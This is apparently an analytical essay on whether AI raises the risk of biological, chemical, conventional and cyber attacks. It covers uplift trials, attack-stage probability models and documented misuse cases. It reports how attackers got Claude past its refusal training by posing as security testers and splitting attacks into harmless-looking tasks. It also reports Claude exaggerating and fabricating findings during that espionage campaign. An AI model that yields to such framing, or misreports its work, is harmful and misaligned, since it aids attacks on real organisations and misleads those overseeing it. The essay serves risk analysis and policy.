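Their example of an expanding threat is spear phishing, in which a fraudster studies a particular victim and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. This works better than sending everyone the same message, but it takes skilled labour. If software does the research and writing, people without the skill can do it too, even if they don't speak the victim's language. Skilled fraudsters can attack far more often. It also becomes worthwhile to target people who weren't worth an afternoon's work, because each attack takes only a few seconds of computing.

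The formula leaves out the increase in frequency because it assumes that each attacker succeeds once. That is wrong for phishing, where one attacker can succeed many times.

New threats are attacks that people couldn't carry out without AI. For example, no team of humans could choose a flight path for every drone in a large swarm. Brundage and colleagues also include attacks on AI systems, such as altering a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it.

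Whether AI creates a new threat is not quite the same question as whether AI is the weapon. If AI designed a pathogen unlike any in nature, the threat would be new, but the weapon would still be the pathogen. In 2025, AI appeared to be expanding the existing threat of biological weapons rather than creating a new one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) found no credible claims that AI models were suggesting previously unknown routes to biological weapons, and describes AI's role as making steps along existing routes easier.

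AI may also affect how many people want to attack. Brundage and colleagues suggest that anonymity and distance from the victims could make some people more willing. Sandbrink adds that if a laboratory feat merely seems more achievable, more people will try it, and one of them may succeed.

### A worked example

The numbers in the following example are invented. A novice must pass five stages, and failing any of them ends the project. Each stage's number is the chance that someone who has passed the earlier stages will pass it.

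| Stage | Without AI | With AI | With perfect advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (knowledge) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Getting materials | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hands-on production | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Working out what went wrong (knowledge) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Delivery | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Whole project** | **0.00018** | **0.00486** | **0.009** |

The chance of completing the project is the product of the five numbers. Without AI, it is 0.00018, or about one in 5,600. AI makes success nine times as likely at one knowledge stage and three times as likely at the other, so the overall chance rises 27-fold, to about one in 206. Advice alone could raise it to at most about one in 111, because even if success at both knowledge stages were certain, the chance of completing the other three would be $0.3 \times 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.009$.

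The risk depends on how many people try. A single novice with AI will still almost certainly fail, but if a thousand novices try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from about 16% without AI to about 99% with it.

Once AI has raised the two knowledge stages in this example, the next large increase would come from hands-on production. A robot that raised that stage from 0.1 to 0.5 would multiply the total by five, while perfecting the AI's advice would less than double it.

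Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use the same kind of multiplication for a six-stage biological attack and explain why a simple product can underestimate the attacker's chance of success. An attacker may have more than one way through a stage. If there are two independent ways to get the materials, each with a 0.3 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.51$. The stages can also get easier over time. Anterola and colleagues think the physical and tacit barriers hold for now, but that automated laboratories and design tools are weakening them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a related model for cyberattacks, which has the further weakness of treating every stage as a complete success or a complete failure, though a partly successful stage can still help or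 hinder the next one.

The larger problem is finding real numbers for the calculation. Anterola and colleagues decline to calculate a total for biology. Sophisticated biological attacks have almost never happened, so nobody can check the estimates against a record of successes and failures.

Righetti still estimates the yearly chance that an individual or a group of up to five causes an epidemic with an engineered virus. He supposes that a future AI enables an extra 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The number of people able to make such a virus then rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%. The risk grows only sevenfold while the number of people grows elevenfold, partly because he assumes that people with less training are also less likely to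 try.

Righetti's estimates are very uncertain. His 90% range for the yearly chance with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, and the lower end equals his central estimate without AI. Six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar but slightly lower figures, with a median of 0.6% a year with AI.

The experts Righetti interviewed didn't think any single step stops every attempt. Many compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Removing one barrier may add little danger if the others are strong, but removing several multiplies the danger.

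Reducing the number of steps in an attack also changes who is most likely to carry it out. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled a chain of steps and a population in which weak actors greatly outnumber powerful ones. When there are many steps, the culprit is most likely to be a powerful actor, because weak actors nearly always fail at one of them. As the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely culprits. An AI that makes success at one step almost certain has much the same effect as removing that step.

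### Many technologies at once

A government might check six dangerous technologies one at a time and find that each has only a 5% chance (also an invented figure) of coming within easy reach of ordinary people. If the six are independent, the chance that at least one will is $1 - 0.95^6$, or about 26%, even though each review looked reassuring.

But if AI is what brings them within reach, they aren't independent. In the extreme case, either all six come within reach or none does. The chance of at least one then falls from 26% to 5%, but the chance of all six rises from one in 64 million to 5%.

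The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI becomes a good enough teacher and planner to give each technology a 50% chance of coming within reach, and that otherwise none of them does. Each technology still has a 5% chance overall. The chance of at least one is now 9.8%, and when that happens, an average of about three of the six come within reach together. Police and health agencies that could cope with one new threat might not cope with three. They would at least have some warning, because once one technology has come within reach, each of the others has a 50% chance instead of 5%.

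The comparison holds each technology's chance at 5%, so we can't conclude from it that a common cause makes the world safer. The fear about AI is that it raises all six chances. If it raised each to 30%, the chance of at least one would be at least 30%, however closely the six were linked.

Attackers also don't need every technology to become easy to misuse. Bruce Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) describes a standard way to represent this in computer security. The attacker's goal is the root of a tree, and the branches are either steps towards it or alternative ways to reach it. Reaching the goal costs as much as all the branches combined if the attacker needs every one, but only as much as the cheapest if any one is enough.

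The average barrier can mislead because an attacker can choose the easiest weapon. Suppose six weapons each take 100 months of work. If AI cuts five of them to 50 months, the average falls to 58 months and the easiest takes 50. If AI instead cuts one weapon to 5 months and leaves the rest unchanged, the average is still 84 months, but an attacker can be ready in 5. For the same reason, making one weapon harder to build helps only until the next easiest becomes the better choice.

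Olvera uses the idea of the easiest route to argue for calm. People who want to cause harm mostly choose guns, bombs, chemicals or cyberattacks, because a virus is slow, can't be aimed and may infect the attacker's own side. AI makes those other weapons easier to use too, so it may not make biological weapons any more attractive by comparison.

This is convincing for most attackers. Someone who wants to destroy a building has no use for a pandemic, however easy AI makes it to start one. It is less convincing for Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, especially those who want nearly everyone dead. Guns and ordinary bombs can't do that, so these people are choosing only among weapons that can, and the easiest of those is the one that matters.

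### Defence, and other general technologies

Some evidence supports the objection that AI also helps defenders. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that during the Covid pandemic, researchers used AI models of proteins to predict how the virus would evade immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. In *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, Whittlestone and Clarke (2022) describe the use of machine learning to predict how Zika and Covid would spread.

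Defenders also have an advantage in the stage model, because an attacker has to pass every stage and making just one much harder lowers the total chance of success. If checks on orders for synthetic DNA cut the novice's chance of getting materials from 0.3 to 0.03, the total chance with AI would fall from 0.00486 to 0.000486. That is 2.7 times the chance without AI, down from 27 times. Sandbrink recommends making such checks compulsory, because turning a digital design into a physical agent requires DNA. He also warns that design tools could produce dangerous sequences that existing checks don't recognize, so the checks would have to improve as the tools do.

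The advantage shrinks when there are many technologies. Screening DNA doesn't stop anyone from making explosives or malicious software, so defenders have to cover each weapon separately while attackers look for one they have neglected. Defence can also be slower, because a screening law may take years to pass, while people can ask a new model for advice on the day it comes out.

Anterola and colleagues make a rough estimate that widely available advanced models would add about $68 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime if defenders gained nothing from AI. If AI also helped defenders prevent three quarters of the added damage from common crimes such as phishing, the figure would fall to about $31 billion. Even if defenders prevented all the added damage from these common crimes, about $18 billion would remain from more sophisticated attacks. Most of the inputs are the researchers' own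 assumptions, so the totals could be far off. Still, AI may favour defenders against some kinds of attack and attackers in others.

The objection that AI isn't special also has some merit. Biologists published the relevant laboratory methods decades ago, and the internet made them easy to find. Brundage and colleagues themselves point out that cheap hobby drones, not AI, let the Islamic State launch attacks from the air. People have also made similar predictions before. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) criticizes a series of forecasts that easier genetic engineering would put biological weapons within reach of amateurs. One, from 2008, described a scenario in which practically anybody of average intelligence could create new organisms in a garage.

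The usual reply is that earlier technologies mostly lowered one barrier each. The internet spread written knowledge, drones made delivery easier, and DNA synthesis helped with materials. AI can lower several barriers at once, and it makes the earlier technologies more useful to people who couldn't have used them without help. A novice can already order DNA, for example, but needs to know what to do with it. When misuse requires success at several stages, the gains from lowering each barrier multiply. On this argument, AI differs from earlier technologies in degree, perhaps a large degree, but not necessarily in kind.

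The failed forecasts are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but they are weaker evidence that the barriers are still high. By Olvera's count, the anthrax letters of 2001 are the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, and very few people seem to have tried anything more ambitious. In the illustrative model, if ten novices attempted the project, the chance that all ten would fail is 95% with AI's help and 99.8% without it. We would therefore learn almost nothing from ten failures about whether the risk had risen 27-fold. We can learn far more from experiments that measure how people do at individual stages with and without AI.

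## Has AI made biological, chemical and conventional weapons easier to build?

The largest experiment of this kind took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to learn skills that someone would need to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, compared those who could use AI with those who could not. ("LLM" stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

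Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The staff told participants what result to produce, but participants had to work out the method themselves and choose materials from a stock list that included things they didn't need.

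The five tasks were measuring out small amounts of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling two loops of DNA, producing a virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. The virus was harmless and the tasks were not steps in a single process, so nobody made anything dangerous. Hong and colleagues decided in advance that their main measure would be the share of people who completed the cell, DNA and virus tasks. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

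Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to about 2.6 times as likely.

Hong and colleagues had planned for far more participants to succeed, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, with so few finishing, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site itself points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn novices into virologists, but it does little to show that they made no difference.

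Results on the individual tasks suggest that AI helped somewhat. With AI, 69% of participants kept their cells alive to the required standard, compared with 55% without it, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. The share of participants who reached each intermediate step was also higher with AI for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main one.

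Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show sterile technique. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

The trial's low completion rates might mean that novices lacked the manual skill, or that the chatbots misled them. Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity research organization, worked with RAND to find out which. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrated on the DNA task. Before starting the lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a stock of 17 and a suitable way of joining them. A chatbot ought to be good at this step because it is a puzzle that can be solved on a screen.

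In the AI group, 60 people ordered materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 people made both loops of DNA, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But many participants had ordered several pieces, only some of them correct. Rodriguez and colleagues read the laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in the final attempt, and found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong pieces and another four had used the wrong method.

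That leaves 29 people who could have succeeded. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about double the 21% from the original count. If all 60 had started from a workable design and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have assembled the DNA. With the other tasks unchanged, the share of people completing all three would have risen from about 5% to about 11%, so about nine in ten would still have failed. This estimate favors the AI, because people who chose the right pieces were probably also more careful at the bench.

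Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They think a new trial could find greater uplift, but no one has tested that forecast yet, and trials are slow. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million and says four people worked on it for over a year. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, developers had replaced most of the models it tested.

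The newest models still make mistakes in planning DNA work. On *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark from October, the best performer was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which produced a correct protocol 27% of the time. Given ten attempts at each of 50 tasks, it never solved 14 of them. It rarely failed for lack of basic knowledge. Most failures were slips that an experienced molecular biologist would catch in a routine check. A novice who asks ten times may well receive a correct plan, but has no easy way to tell which of the ten it is. (Trying them all in the laboratory would reveal the answer, at the cost of time and materials.)

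Laboratory robots might reduce the need for laboratory skill. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes a model that wrote the instructions for a robot to carry out a routine DNA assembly, and corrected its code whenever the software reported an error. All three runs produced the right DNA, but they covered only that procedure, and the researchers already had the robot.

### Tests on a screen

AI helps novices much more when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people without biological expertise difficult problems from eight sets of tests. Some problems took up to 13 hours. Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and did longer programming tasks either with AI or without it. The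 models again dated from mid-2025.

With AI, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On a test of practical problem-solving in virology, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while expert virologists scored 22% without AI. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores.

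Novices using AI often did worse than the AI did alone. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices using AI scored 25%. The novices didn't know how to make full use of the AI, which may also help explain the disappointing result in the laboratory.

AI gave no advantage in one of the eight sets, a long exercise in virus design. Participants without AI scored slightly higher than those with it (58% against 53%). Everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, which Zhang and colleagues suggest turned a search for information into a reading exercise. If they are right, much of AI's benefit to novices comes from finding the relevant paper. An accidental omission from the instructions makes this comparison less reliable than the others.

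### Tests of attack plans

AI developers often test whether AI helps people write a better plan for an attack. In 2024, RAND reported no significant difference between plans that teams wrote with and without models from the summer of 2023. The same year, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, some with GPT-4 and some with only the internet. Those with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Anthropic's trials in 2025 found a notable improvement but had only eight to ten participants.

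The results for experts have since become stronger. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report published with the model) describes a trial in which 33 biologists with PhDs wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI earned about 64% of the available marks, against 37% for those with the internet alone. None of the plans was fully workable. The tests changed between trials, so the results don't establish a trend, but they are what we would expect if the models were getting better.

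The largest planning study is Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The researchers recruited 527 people with at most some undergraduate training in the relevant science and gave each a fictional attacker to impersonate, a budget and a target. Some planned with a search engine, some with an unreleased model, and some wrote a plan with the search engine and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

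Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. AI gave material uplift only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It helped least with biological weapons. For chemical weapons, it improved the practical side of revised plans but not the science.

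This fits the point that AI can lower the threshold for using one partner technology while barely changing it for another. But an improvement that falls short of the standard for uplift can still matter. Good teaching also did not seem to be enough to make a plan likely to succeed. The experts judged at least 19% of the conversations in every field to be as good as instruction from an experienced teacher with a PhD, yet they gave the AI-assisted biological plans about a 7% chance of delivering a weapon and the radiological plans a 23% chance. These percentages are judgements about documents, because nobody could test the plans. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and when Gupta and colleagues repeated the test, the model no longer met the standard for uplift.

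Some developers have started to use a different baseline. In November 2026 the company Reflection compared its Beam model with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, instead of with the internet. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether Beam gave a novice more help than Kimi K3 in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The result was not statistically significant. This kind of comparison measures how much Reflection's own release adds to the danger, but not how much help the two models give in total. A long series of releases could each add almost nothing to the one before while the overall uplift kept growing.

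Many official assessments now rest on what developers can't rule out. The International AI Safety Report 2026 notes that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer say this with confidence about its current models. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show how much the models actually help.

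Whether a model is willing to help is also a separate question from whether it can. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic found that two of its models sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons when they were operating a computer. This shows that the safeguards sometimes fail, but whether the help mattered depends partly on what the user could have found elsewhere.

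### How much does inexperience protect us?

The low completion rates in the laboratory matter more if practical skill takes years to acquire. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes, argues from history that it does. She argues that past programmes struggled to use the knowledge and materials they had. Much of the expertise belonged to particular people and teams and was hard to pass on in documents. Poor management made this worse, as did secrecy, which kept people from learning from one another's mistakes.

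The cult Aum Shinrikyo is often cited because it had money and trained scientists but failed to produce a working biological weapon. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a Tokyo building. Nobody is known to have caught anthrax, because the cult had used a strain harmless enough for animal vaccines. Its attempts to use botulinum toxin also failed.

But the anthrax failure is weak evidence about how much hands-on skill matters. Anyone who understood the difference between strains would have known that the attack could not work, and chatbots are strongest at this kind of explicit knowledge. The cult's other problems, including its secrecy and its deference to an erratic leader, are harder to fix with good answers, and a leader who ignores scientists can also ignore a chatbot.

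Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply for SecureBio that the phrase "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They distinguish muscle memory from judgement that experts could write down but usually don't, and from know-how that is spread across a team. They then estimate how long a beginner needs for each level of skill:

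| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting and sterile work | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document describes | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the last kind of skill is a real barrier, but claim that the simplest route to biological harm doesn't require it. As evidence that the basic skills are common, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international genetic engineering competition each year. Most of those students had teachers and a working laboratory, which a secret attacker might not have.

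The Active Site trial provides some evidence for each side. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the participants without AI taught themselves. This supports Jia and colleagues. But very few people in either group completed the whole sequence, even though the organizers had bought the equipment, set up the laboratory and divided the work into separate tasks, all of which a real attacker would have to do. Still, the 39 four-hour sessions add up to 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. If the basic skills take "weeks to months", failure after four weeks is weak evidence about someone prepared to spend a year.

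The two sides disagree about which rows of the table an attack requires. Ouagrham-Gormley's main cases are states that wanted large, dependable supplies of a weapon, which required the expert judgement at the bottom of the table. Someone who wanted to start an epidemic would not need large supplies, because a contagious virus multiplies by itself. Responsible scientists can't settle by public demonstration whether the skills in the upper rows would be enough to start an epidemic. Jia and colleagues offer the opinion of specialists with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, which is useful evidence but weaker than a trial.

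### More dangerous weapons

The evidence so far has mostly concerned whether AI lowers the minimum skill needed to build a weapon. The best evidence that AI could also expand what experts can build comes from work on AI-designed bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. In 2025 a team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute built about 300 of these designs and found that 16 worked.

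This shows that a model can propose a whole genome that functions in the real world, though only a very small one. The team's template virus has 11 genes, while viruses in the family that includes smallpox have roughly 200, according to Anthropic's report. The team also had the expertise to build the designs and could test hundreds of them on dishes of bacteria. Nobody has an equivalent way to test how well a new virus spreads between people, so before releasing a virus, its designer would have little idea whether the design had worked. That would be a serious problem for a state that wanted a predictable weapon, though it might matter less to a nihilist.

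Developers now test whether models can do research of this kind, as well as whether they can help novices. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three recent tests. In one, OpenAI asks a model to predict the results of 21 unpublished academic experiments. In another, OpenAI asks it to invent new methods of computational biology. In the third, from Sequitur Research, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra carries out simulated laboratory work. A model that did well on all three would be more useful to a professional than to a beginner.

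The users in the five biological cases in Anthropic's report were working scientists, many of them in state-supported programmes, and the company does not claim that they intended harm. One spent weeks using older Claude models to plan research on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Another had Claude Opus 5 spend about an hour drafting an entire grant application for research on viruses related to smallpox, including the main hypothesis and the experimental design. The stated aim was to learn how to weaken such a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Two more used Claude to design or redesign toxins, mostly for medical purposes.

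Anthropic judges that the help with bird flu was mainly clerical, and attributes this partly to its filters, which had confined the researcher to its weakest models. In the other cases, Claude seems to have saved experts time on work they could already do. That doesn't increase the number of people able to make a weapon, but it could raise the ceiling by letting a state programme move faster or explore more possibilities. Anthropic found about 35 separate biological research efforts in a month of activity that it linked to institutions of hostile states, and most were ordinary civilian science. The company does not regard its cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat.

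### Bombs and missiles

Attackers have already consulted chatbots before setting off bombs. On 1 January 2025 an American special forces soldier shot himself and blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas, slightly injuring seven people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Prosecutors said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives, and that another man had supplied him with chemicals.

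It is hard to say how much the chatbots helped. The soldier had military training, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him only information that was already public. The Palm Springs bomber needed chemicals, which a chatbot could not supply. People have built bombs using instructions from books and websites for decades, so either man might have managed with a search engine. The Palm Springs bomber's motive is more relevant to Bostrom's argument. He believed it is wrong to bring people into existence and apparently wanted life to end, which puts him close to the apocalyptic residual, but the weapon he was able to build was a car bomb.

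In the most serious weapons case in Anthropic's report, a group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. The group used Claude to write and test the software that steers a rocket and keeps it stable. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code.

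The group test-fired a guided rocket, and the test apparently failed. Within hours, its members went back to Claude to ask why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. Its filters blocked many of their requests, but not all.

Claude did the work of software engineers. The group already had rocket hardware and knew how to work with it, and Anthropic says the same of the other groups that used Claude to develop weapons. This kind of uplift is different from the one people fear in biology. It lets an organization that can already build rockets do without a team of expensive, hard-to-recruit specialists. Judging by the failed test, Claude had not completely replaced them.

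A user in China, probably working with a defence manufacturer, had Claude write a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes, then act as a hostile reviewer to improve it. Another user in China built software for planning attacks on air defences. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers and prepare paperwork for military and civilian goods, including about 40 items in a single tender.

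We can't tell from these cases how common such use is. Anthropic sees only its own customers, catches only some of those who misuse its models, and chose the most notable cases to publish. The company says AI replaced engineers and clerks, which is plausible, but there was no comparison group, so no one knows how far the Yemeni group would have got with ordinary programmers and free software.

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tried to measure some of the abilities involved. Researchers asked models to write software that would fly a simulated drone into a vehicle. Each model had 12 launches per trial and could improve its code after every launch. Against a brightly coloured parked car, Claude Opus 5 hit on 80% of launches, compared with 15% for the open-weight Kimi K3. Across all nine versions of the task, including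 moving and camouflaged vehicles, Opus 5 hit on 20% of launches and Kimi K3 on 1.6%.

These results show that the best models can do part of a weapons engineer's job, at least in a simulation, but not how much faster a human engineer would work with a model's help. Anthropic also notes that access to materials and manufacturing equipment remains an important limit for now. That limit is much weaker for small drones, whose parts are cheap and widely available, than for long-range missiles.

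### Applying the two tests

The Yemeni case comes close to a real removal test, because Anthropic banned the group's accounts. The group kept its rockets, its expertise, whatever software Claude had already written, and a simulator it had built that works without Claude. Future work might go more slowly, but the weapon does not depend on the AI once the guidance software is finished. The case also fails the AI-alone test, since a person with only Claude, a computer and a network connection would have guidance software but no rocket.

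In the biological and chemical plans, the grant applications and the two bombings, the harm would likewise come from a virus, a chemical or an explosive, and the AI would have helped someone obtain or use it. Where these cases show any effect, it is threshold-lowering, and it has been clearest for people who already had skills and equipment.

One case in Anthropic's report is harder to classify. A small freelance team in Russia used Claude to write software for a swarm of explosive drones, tested it in simulation and loaded parts of it onto real circuit boards. Claude's role was the same as in Yemen, and the drones would not need it in flight. But the team also designed the drones to carry their own small language model, which could choose targets, including people, and order the explosion without human approval. Without that model, the drones would need human pilots.

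## Is AI itself the weapon in cyberattacks and drone attacks?

A cyberattack consists entirely of code and messages, so an AI agent can carry one out as well as plan it. The agent can search the target's software for a flaw, write a program that takes advantage of the flaw (an "exploit"), run the program, read the result and decide what to try next. By contrast, a person with perfect instructions for growing a virus still has to grow it in a laboratory.

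In the invented example of the novice and the virus, even flawless advice left three of the five stages as hard as before. A cyberattack has few stages that AI can't make easier, so the overall chance of success can keep rising if models become good enough at every step. Attackers can also practice faster. A contaminated cell culture sets an attacker back days, while a failed exploit usually wastes only seconds, though it may alert the defenders.

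Distance also protects the attacker. Nautilus describes a case from a book by Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum, in which a man in California tricked women and teenage girls into installing malicious software, then spied on them and blackmailed them. The FBI caught him, and he went to prison for six years. Wittes and Blum point out that he might have got away with it if he had been in a country unable or unwilling to pursue him.

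### A spying campaign that Claude mostly carried out

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organizations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

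Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. A person chose each target, and copies of Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, collected passwords, tried them on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. At the busiest times they carried out several operations a second. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude went through a database for two to six hours before a person spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to take.

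Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The attackers got around the training by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also divided each attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own.

The campaign is weaker evidence that AI itself is the weapon than "80 to 90%" makes it sound. The attackers were well-funded professionals who had built their own software to coordinate the copies of Claude. They still had to approve each escalation, such as moving from looking at a network to attacking it. They also had to check Claude's results, because it often exaggerated them and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. In 2025, Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though the obstacle has probably shrunk since.

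The attackers did almost all of this with free tools that legitimate security testers use, such as network scanners and password crackers. The campaign shows a skilled team saving labour, much as the rocket builders in Yemen used Claude instead of hiring programmers. Anthropic infers that less experienced groups could now "potentially" attack on the same scale, which may well be true, but the campaign does not demonstrate it. The only account of the campaign comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude, and it does not list any of the attackers' addresses or files for outside investigators to check.

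Anthropic banned the accounts, which comes close to carrying out the removal test. The group lost the AI that had been doing most of the work, but kept its free tools and any passwords and data it had already stolen. It had also apparently passed some of its access to other teams. A little of the harm could therefore continue without the AI, but the group had nothing left comparable to a flask of virus. The result of the AI-alone test is clearer. Claude, a computer, a network connection and some free software were enough for the break-ins, so in form the AI was the weapon. However, both tests are about *mass* harm, and a few intrusions by spies fall far short of that.

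### Criminals with less skill

Evidence about unskilled attackers comes from other cases. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including hospitals and emergency services, and then demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic notes that people directed this operation much more closely than the later spying campaign. The same month, Anthropic described a seller of ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller charged $400 to $1,200 for a kit and apparently couldn't have written the difficult parts without Claude.

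The removal test gives different results for these two cases. The ransomware kits still work without Claude, so there the AI helped to build a familiar weapon. The data thief, however, relied on an AI agent to break in.

Amazon's security staff described a larger case in February 2026. A Russian-speaking attacker or small group used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. They had limited technical skill. They tried weak passwords on devices whose owners had left the control panels open to the internet, and didn't find any new flaws. When they met a well-defended network, they mostly moved on to look for an easier one.

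As Brundage and colleagues predicted in 2018, AI let people of modest ability phish far more victims, but a patient human could already have attacked any of those victims without AI.

### How good are the models at attacking?

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, has measured their cyberattack skills since 2023. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. In 2025, a model completed a task requiring up to ten years of experience for the first time. AISI has had to keep building harder tests, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

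One of AISI's measures is the length of task that a model can complete alone, based on the time a human expert would need. AISI had 95 such tasks by the spring of 2026, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Each task requires the model to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

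AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) describes how this figure has grown. In November 2025 the institute estimated that it was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 the estimated doubling time was 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth each year. Then two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, beat both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt. At that point the test could no longer measure how good the best models were.

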